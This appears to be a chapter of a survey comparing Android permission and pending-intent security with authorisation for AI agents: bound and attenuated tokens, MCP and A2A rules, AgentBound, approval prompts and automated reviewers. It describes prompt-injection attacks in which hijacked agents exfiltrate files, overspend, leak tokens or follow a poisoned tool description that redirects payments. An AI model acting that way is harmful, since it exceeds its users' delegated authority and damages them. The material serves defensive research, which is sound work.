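None of these rules controls who holds a pending intent. *Exploiting PendingIntent Provenance Confusion to Spoof Android SDK Authentication* (Khinda, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit this. Some companies' apps accept requests from partner apps and have to determine which partner is calling. One method is to ask the caller for a pending intent and look up its creator. Android reports the creator correctly, but a malicious app can copy a partner's pending intent from a notification and present it as its own.

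Khinda's demonstration worked on Android 14 with both mutable and immutable pending intents. The user first had to let the malicious app read notifications, a permission that many smartwatch and automation apps request. According to Khinda, WhatsApp used this kind of check in its one-tap login feature, and its owner, Meta, planned to retire the method in April 2026. A direct connection to a service is safer because Binder supplies the user ID of the app that is actually calling.

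### Bearer tokens and bound tokens

AI agents usually carry authority in access tokens, which are data that a server accepts as proof of permission. A bearer token works for anyone who presents it. Even if nobody can alter its contents, it can still reach the wrong party, just as an immutable pending intent can.

A stolen bearer token can also be more useful to an attacker than a pending intent, because a pending intent permits one prepared action, while a token for a mail service might permit reading, sending and deleting mail until it expires. If an agent's software puts the token in the model's context, a prompt injection could get the model to reveal it.

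A bound token works only for the holder it was issued to. For example, it can be tied to a public key, so that the caller has to prove it has the matching private key. Two internet standards do this. Mutual TLS uses certificates on both sides of the encrypted connection, and DPoP has the caller sign a short proof for each request. Either way, a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

Binding would prevent the kind of impersonation Khinda demonstrated, but it does little against prompt injection. A hijacked agent still has its own private key, so it can make the attacker's request with a valid token and proof.

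### How attenuation works

Attenuation limits the damage in that case. An agent that delegates a task passes on only the part of its authority that the task needs. If S₀ is the set of actions the user permits and Lᵢ is the limit set at hop i, the authority at each hop is:

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ ∩ Lᵢ

Every set is therefore contained in the one before it, and no agent can pass on more than it received. Suppose a user asks for a flight that costs no more than $400:

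| Handover | What the token permits |
|---|---|
| User to orchestrator | Read the calendar, search for flights, pay up to $400 |
| Orchestrator to booking agent | Search for flights, pay up to $400 |
| Booking agent to payment agent | Make one payment of up to $310 to a named airline |

If a hostile web page leads the booking agent to request a token for $900, the limit stays at $400. If the payment agent tries to read the calendar, the calendar server rejects the request. If the orchestrator had passed on its own bearer token unchanged, the payment agent could have read the calendar and spent the full $400 anywhere.

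In attenuation, the sender passes on a smaller part of its authority for one task. Privilege reduction instead cuts a recipient's own permissions down to those its sender holds. An attenuated token limits only the actions that depend on it. If the payment agent also has a permanent password for the user's bank, an attacker can use that instead.

Some token formats, such as macaroons and Biscuit, support attenuation directly. Any holder can add a restriction before passing the token on, but no holder can remove one. Alternatively, a central service can issue a new, narrower token at each hop.

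### Four threats and four frameworks

Dantuluri and Sundi, whose tests of agent frameworks appeared earlier, wanted to know whether existing systems provide these protections. They assumed that an attacker fully controls what an agent's model writes, and asked whether the agent could still exceed the authority delegated to it. They considered four threats:

- **Confused deputy:** Hardy's problem, with an agent as the deputy.
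- **Token theft:** an attacker copies a token and uses it from somewhere else.
- **Privilege escalation:** injected text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task doesn't need.
- **Compromised sub-agent:** an attacker takes over a sub-agent that received too much authority.

By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen prevented none of the four attacks, while MCP partly prevented token theft and left developers to prevent the other three. These results don't show how often developers add their own protections.

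The researchers also built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that issues tokens and checks every tool call. When an agent delegates work, the broker issues a new token that grants narrower authority, expires soon and works only for the recipient. Revoking a token also disables every token derived from it.

The broker blocked all four threats and 11 attacks on its own design. It also rejected 200,000 forged tokens, but the 11 targeted attacks are better evidence because random forgeries would almost never pass a sound signature check. In a further test, an attacker who could present the victim's identity credential could also use the victim's token, as expected. Each decision took the broker about 2.6 microseconds.

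The result for confused deputies is limited because the broker checks only whether an action falls within the token's scope, whereas Dantuluri and Sundi define the threat as the misuse of authority the agent really has. The broker can stop a hijacked agent from going beyond its task, but would presumably allow a harmful action within it. Dantuluri and Sundi also tested the broker without a live model and did not connect it to any of the frameworks.

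### What MCP and A2A require

MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth 2.1, a standard for giving software limited access to an online account. The July 2026 revision requires each token to name the server it is for, so a token for a calendar server won't work on a mail server. This rule limits where a thief can use a token, but it doesn't tie the token to its holder.

The table compares the protections that matter most for delegation, based on the specification analysis by Dantuluri and Sundi:

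| Protection | A standard that offers it | MCP, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Record of who delegated to whom | OAuth Token Exchange | Not across a chain of agents |
| Narrower authority at each hop | Macaroons, Biscuit | No |
| Token bound to its holder | Mutual TLS, DPoP | Partly, by tying it to one server |
| Short-lived tokens | OAuth 2.1 | Yes |
| Checks made outside the model | OAuth 2.1 | Partly |

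They found no single standard that covered all eight requirements on their longer list, and no standard way to combine the existing ones for agents. Their assessment of MCP is less certain on some of the other requirements, because two of their tables conflict on key rotation, revocation and audit records.

Many MCP servers fall short of the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 live remote servers, which found that more than 40% offered tools without any authentication. The study also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

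A2A's rules on authentication and encryption identify the caller and protect the message in transit, but they don't require an agent to narrow its authority before delegating. A server could follow these rules and still accept a bearer token with far more access than the task needs.

### Bounded Agents

A chain of narrow tokens can still permit a harmful sequence of actions. An agent may need both to read confidential files and to send email, and an attacker can combine the two to steal the files. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) presents a design that restricts such combinations as well as single actions.

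The design describes an agent's scope as S = (R, A, D, X). R is the set of resources the agent may use, A the types of action, D the classes of data, and X the pairs of actions that must not occur in the same session. When one agent delegates to another, the software combines the delegator's scope with the limits of the recipient's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The sets of permitted things can only shrink, while the set of forbidden pairs can only grow. A gateway outside the model then makes six checks before each action:

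1. The caller has a verified identity in the delegation chain.
2. The action is within scope and budget, and doesn't complete a forbidden combination.
3. The request belongs to the current task and policy version.
4. A high-impact action has a single-use approval for its exact details.
5. The gateway can record the action in a protected log.
6. The action fits the task that the user declared at the start.

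Muruaga proves two guarantees. The first is that an agent's "blast radius", the set of resources it could affect with its remaining budget, never grows from one hop to the next. Formally, BR(pᵢ) ⊆ BR(pᵢ₋₁), where BR(pᵢ) is the blast radius of the agent at hop i. This holds because the scope can't widen and each agent inherits the budget already spent. The blast radius may stay the same, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that a sub-agent has little power.

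The other guarantee is that no sequence of permitted actions can produce an outcome the policy forbids. For every forbidden outcome, X must include at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires, and the gateway must handle requests one at a time. The gateway then refuses whichever action of the pair comes later. The guarantee covers only one session, so an attacker can get past the check by reading a file in one session and sending it in another.

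To test the design without relying on a model's resistance, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool calls directly into AgentDojo tasks. For InjecAgent, the test checked whether the gateway would allow the attacker's call:

| Attack | Success without the design | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the test | 0% |
| AgentDojo: deleting things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
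| AgentDojo: changing things, such as calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent: stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |

The zeros depend on the list of forbidden pairs. When Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9% of InjecAgent's data theft attacks succeeded. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the protection also reduced the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that agents completed by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points if a simulated person approved high-impact actions.

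Since both benchmarks test single agents, the evidence on delegation comes from 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight hops. The software made the expected decision in all of them, but Muruaga wrote both the scenarios and the software.

### When the attacker has the signing key

Any system of signed tokens also depends on who can sign them. Safin and colleagues write that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". In their four-agent test, the compromised reviewing agent had the signing key, so only the separate policy check stopped its unsafe requests.

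The 60 tasks covered 13 types of action on 1,000 email records. In three runs with both the token and policy checks in place, the compromised reviewer approved every unsafe task, but none of those tasks reached the database.

In the main tests, the policy copied the labels that the researchers used to score the tasks, so it was bound to block the unsafe ones. The researchers repeated the attacks with a hand-written list of permitted actions and scopes that did not use the labels. This list also blocked every unsafe task.

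Developers can also reduce the danger by keeping signing keys away from agents. An Android app holds only a reference to a pending intent, while the system keeps the original, so an app that steals the reference can't use it to create more pending intents in the creator's name. Similarly, agents have to ask Dantuluri and Sundi's broker for each new token. If a reviewing agent signs its own approvals, however, an attacker who steals its key can create more approvals in its name.

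### A valid token used for the wrong purpose

Even a narrow, bound token from a trustworthy issuer can't show why an agent is using it. In the InjecAgent tests, 60.4% of direct harm attacks got past Muruaga's design, each using a single action the agent was allowed to take. An agent with permission to send payments, for instance, can send one to the wrong person.

Muruaga's sixth check compares actions with the user's declared task, but only by type of action and resource. Of the 609 AgentDojo attacks in the main security test, 18 succeeded. Fourteen of these used the same type of action as the user's task (12 created a calendar event and two changed a scheduled payment). The other four, which deleted files, succeeded because the list of forbidden pairs did not include reading and deleting.

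Naming the payee, the amount or the file makes a token more specific. This works when the user or ordinary code knows the right values before the agent reads any untrusted text. In the flight example, the token can name the airline and cap the price, but the user wants the agent to choose the flight, so a false timetable could still lead the agent to spend $310 on the wrong one.

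## Permission lists, user approval and who can enforce them

A narrow token limits what an agent can do in one task, but someone also has to decide what each program may do at all. On Android, the developer lists the permissions an app may use, and the user approves the sensitive ones. Researchers have proposed a similar list for MCP servers, and coding agents already ask users to approve individual actions. Approval protects users only if they pay attention to what they approve. For a list to work, someone must be able to make developers write it and software enforce it.

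### The manifest and the installation screen

An Android app can use a permission only if its developer has listed it in the manifest. This limit holds even if nobody reads the list. For example, if a calculator app's manifest doesn't list permission to read text messages, an attacker who exploits a flaw in the app can't use it to read them.

Many Android developers request permissions their apps do not need. *SoK: Lessons Learned From Android Security Research* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2016) cites studies that found this in 30% to 44.8% of apps.

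Before Android 6, the list also served as a warning. The last page before installation showed the permissions an app requested, and the user could accept all of them or cancel. Google did not review apps in its store at the time, so it relied on this page to alert users to invasive ones.

To test whether the warning worked, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones (*Android Permissions*, 2012). In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 laboratory participants with usable results, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but did not look, and ten had never noticed them. The laboratory group was small, but the share who looked was close to the survey's, which makes the result more convincing.

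Most people also misunderstood the permissions. Only eight of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. An answer had to include every correct option and no wrong ones to count as correct, but 53% of the answers included at least one correct option. Android's wording probably caused some of the mistakes. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under "Services that cost you money", and 27 people thought the permission let an app charge their credit card, almost as many as the 30 who knew it let an app place calls.

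The warnings did help some people. One in five laboratory participants could describe a time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation. The researchers suggested that this minority could warn others through app reviews, which 71% of survey respondents had read before their last installation. But three laboratory participants said they had stopped looking at permissions. About 90% of apps showed a permission warning, so the warning did little to distinguish dangerous apps from ordinary ones.

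### Requests while an app runs

In Android 6, Google moved requests for dangerous permissions to run time because, as Mayrhofer and colleagues explain, it had realised that users could not decide well at installation. A request for the camera is easier to judge if the user has just pressed a button to take a photo.

However, apps often use their permissions when the user isn't looking at the app. For *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified phones to use as their main phones for a week. The phones recorded 27 million requests for protected resources. About 75% of the requests came when the user had no visible sign that the app was running, including the 60% of all requests that came while the screen was off.

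At the end of the week, participants saw screenshots of what they had been doing when an app made a sensitive request. They wanted to block 35% of these 423 requests, and 30 of the 36 participants wanted to block at least one. For about half of the requests they wanted to block, they thought the app did not need the access to do its job. One participant, for example, could not see why an alarm clock needed their location. Participants gave these opinions afterwards, so they might have chosen differently in the middle of a task.

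Android could not have asked the user to approve every request. Apps obtained the user's location, messages or browsing history, or sent a text message, about 5,100 times per person per day, or once every 17 seconds. If Android asked only the first time, a user might allow an app to see their location while looking at a map, and the app could then keep tracking them in the background.

Google later added choices that deal with part of this problem. Since Android 10, users have been able to let an app access their location only while they are using the app. Android 11 extended this option to the camera and microphone, and added permissions that last for one use. Mayrhofer and colleagues also recommend pickers, which make approval part of the task. If the user picks one contact to share, the app gets only that contact.

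Android's designers aim to allow an action only if the user, the app's developer and the platform all consent. An MCP server often runs with much less protection.

### What MCP servers can do

Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer with the same access as the agent that started them, and MCP has no enforced equivalent of Android's manifest. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, searched the code of 2,562 servers for four kinds of sensitive operation:

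| Resource | Servers that use it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 1,438 | 56% |
| System functions, such as running other programs | 1,237 | 48% |
| Files | 613 | 24% |
| Memory | 25 | 1% |

These figures show what the servers' code can do, and most of it may be harmless. A weather server has to use the network, for example. But a user can't easily tell whether the same server also runs commands, and MCP doesn't prevent this. Li, Li and colleagues describe a server for publishing blog posts that could run commands and copy files without restriction.

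### How AgentBound limits a server

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) adapts Android's manifest for MCP servers. A server's developer lists the general capabilities the server needs, such as reading files, running commands or connecting to the network. *AgentBound* bases these capabilities on Android's permissions, but drops those that apply only to phones and adds some for desktop computers.

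When the agent starts the server, the user limits the capabilities to particular folders and web addresses. AgentBound then runs the server in a container, an isolated environment that starts with no outside access, and grants only the access that both the manifest and the user allow. Developers don't have to change the server's code.

Suppose an agent writes documentation for a program, using one server to handle files and another to read web pages. An attacker alters a tool's description so that the model tries to erase each file it reads and send the contents to an outside website. The file server is allowed to write only to the documentation file, and the web server is allowed to contact only an approved reference site. Both steps fail even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

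Most existing servers have no manifest, so the researchers used language models to generate manifests for 296 popular ones. They report that 80.9% were correct, but this figure is based on only 21 manifests. They sent 96 to the servers' developers and got no reply for 74% of them. Developers gave a clear verdict on 21 and accepted 17.

In a second, larger check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests matched 28 of the handwritten ones exactly and agreed with them on 96.5% of individual capabilities. Most of the differences were capabilities missing from the generated manifests. A missing capability may stop a server from working, but an unnecessary one would give an attacker extra access.

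According to the generated manifests, 74% of the servers needed to read files, but Li, Li and colleagues found that only 24% of the servers in their sample used files at all. The studies used different samples and methods, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for MCP servers in general.

The container slowed each operation by an average of 0.6 milliseconds on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds on Linux. Starting a server took about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds longer, which would matter little in a long session. Setup may be a bigger burden than these delays. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability.

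### Attacks that stay within the list

AgentBound blocked two of the four attacks in one public collection of malicious servers and six of the ten in another. Another server in the second collection combined several attacks, and AgentBound could stop only some of them.

The other attacks needed no access beyond what the manifests allowed, or targeted only the model. In one, the description of a server that told the time contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments. A different server, which had permission to make payments, made them. Bühler and colleagues deliberately did not aim to prevent attacks that affect only the model's reasoning or output. They also acknowledge that access control can't prevent misuse of the access a server needs for its job.

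Android's manifest has the same limit. The Settings app had permission to switch Wi-Fi on and off, and it used this permission on behalf of an app that lacked it. A manifest can reduce what a deputy can do for an attacker, but it doesn't show the deputy whose request it is carrying out.

AgentBound is also a research system. MCP's specification makes the host, the application that runs the agent, responsible for enforcing policies and obtaining consent, so a server without a manifest works normally in any host that doesn't require one.

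### How people approve agents' actions

Coding agents often ask for approval before they run a command or change a file. An Android prompt names a type of access, such as the camera, that means much the same thing each time, but an agent may write a new command for every step. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let the Agent Do It?* that a developer has to judge both what the command will do and whether it fits the task. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that how closely people checked depended on their trust in the agent, the time they had and the possible consequences.

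Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for access to the internet, outside services and connected tools (36%). An agent would need this second kind of access to contact another company's agent.

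Developers who closely reviewed most or all of an agent's code were not much more careful about approving its actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved actions without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to check approval requests less closely.

Of the developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The survey can't show what caused the gap.

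Those results rely on developers' accounts of their own behavior. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports actual behavior, finding that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users did reject 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to object when they had something easier to judge.

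Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a coding study, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one to approve a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and Anthropic used the results to support a change to its product. Still, the decline resembles what some Android users reported in 2012, that they had stopped reading warnings that appeared for almost every app.

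### What an approval leaves out

Even an attentive user may not have enough information to decide whether to approve an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents use files, found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. It attributes 80 of these to users who had set the agent to approve everything automatically and 31 to prompts that did not explain the effect of an action, with some problems counted in both groups. For example, a prompt may name a setup script without describing what the script will do.

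*Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that 40 of 111 approval records omitted at least one effect of the approved step. The number fell to 17 when the researchers treated effects implied by the type of command as disclosed, and to 13 when they also used other information available before the approval. A more informative prompt could therefore have disclosed many of the missing effects, but not all.

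Approval prompts can also omit the message that led to the action. In the Now Assist test, a prompt might have shown the administrator that an agent wanted to change a record. The administrator would have had a much better reason to refuse if the prompt had also shown that the instruction came from another user's ticket.

Rules that users write in advance could reduce the number of prompts, but they may not improve decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested plain-language rules about consequences such as spending money or deleting data. In the experiment, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. According to Salerno and colleagues, the participants' own rules blocked fewer unrequested actions than individual prompts or an automated reviewer did. In most cases where an agent went beyond its task,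 a person had explicitly approved the action as it came up.

### Automated review

Another option is to ask users less often. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) proposed that a phone allow requests that fit the situation, refuse those that don't, and ask the user only when it can't decide. Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code applies a similar idea to agents. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, reviews each tool call. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

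The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers and did not get worse during long sessions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested it with attacks inserted into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which made 720 prompt injection attempts. None succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the extra safeguards, so the models themselves accounted for most of this resistance. Automated review had a clearer effect with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automated review. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

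An automated reviewer doesn't tire, but any attack it consistently misses could work against many users. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Who can impose a fix

In their 2016 review, Acar and colleagues identified the groups that could introduce defences on Android. Most have a rough counterpart among agents:

| Android | What this group can change | Closest counterpart for agents |
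|---|---|---|
| Platform developer, mainly Google | The rules that all apps and devices build on | None that covers all agents |
| Device maker, such as Samsung | Protections on its own devices | Company that sells an agent or agent platform |
| Library provider | Apps that include its code | Maker of an agent framework |
| Provider of development tools | Warnings and checks while developers write code | Maker of a code scanner for agents |
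| App store | Which apps it distributes | Registry of agents or MCP servers |
| App developer | Its own apps | Developer of an agent or server |
| User | What to install and allow | User or administrator |

The review criticises researchers for proposing so many changes to Android itself when other groups could have introduced defences with less disruption. For example, makers of development tools could have warned about unsafe code, and app stores could have checked apps for dangerous mistakes as well as malware. The review also concludes that a single user has a negligible effect on everyone else's security.

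Google has an unusual combination of powers to enforce security rules on Android. It can apply a new rule to apps that target a particular Android version, as it did with exported components and pending intents. Developers could avoid the rule by targeting an older version, but Google Play requires new apps and updates to target a recent one. Mayrhofer and colleagues note that this lets Google remove functions that apps have abused. Manufacturers must also pass compatibility tests, which include security requirements, to advertise their devices as Android.

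These powers have limits. Hundreds of manufacturers make Android devices, so changes can take a long time to reach users. In 2016, many devices received no system updates. People can also install apps from outside Google Play, where the rule about recent versions doesn't apply.

For agents, control is divided much further:

- **MCP** defines the messages between agents and servers but leaves enforcement to hosts. A new requirement doesn't disable a server that ignores it.
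- **A2A** leaves each company to decide which agents to trust and what its own agent may do.
- **Agent frameworks** could check the values in every tool call by default. This would protect the projects that adopted the new version, but not those built with another framework.
- **Company platforms** can change the defaults for their own customers. They can't change how an outside agent behaves.

An attack between two companies' agents may pass through all four. If one adds a check, the attacker may find another route, or the request may already have enough authority to pass the check.

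### Large vendors as platform owners

This division would matter less if a few large companies controlled most of the agents people use, because such companies can act quickly. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans a week later. In October, it announced the same change for most Claude apps. The developers of MCP servers did not have to update anything. Google moved far more slowly on exported components, but it also had to avoid breaking many other companies' apps.

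A vendor could also pressure those outside developers. Because MCP leaves enforcement to the host, the maker of a popular host could refuse to start any local server without a manifest, or run every such server in a container. Developers who wanted to reach that host's users would have to cooperate, much as Android developers follow Google Play's rules. AgentBound would make this easier because it works with existing servers.

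Phone makers have even more direct control. An agent that runs on an Android phone is subject to Android's rules, and Google has already restricted the accessibility functions that malicious apps abused. A manufacturer that builds an agent into its phones controls both the agent and the operating system, so it could make the system check app certificates for the agent to defend against imitation apps.

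The argument is strongest for agents and tools that stay on one company's devices or platform. If an assistant sends a request to another company's agent over A2A, the assistant's maker can limit what the assistant sends and how it uses the reply, but can't control the receiving agent's permissions. Likewise, a container on the user's computer can't confine an MCP server that runs elsewhere.

Vendors also have to be willing to make the change. Anthropic initially left auto mode optional for Enterprise plan customers, and users who had set a different default kept it. ServiceNow could also have changed Now Assist's defaults but chose not to.
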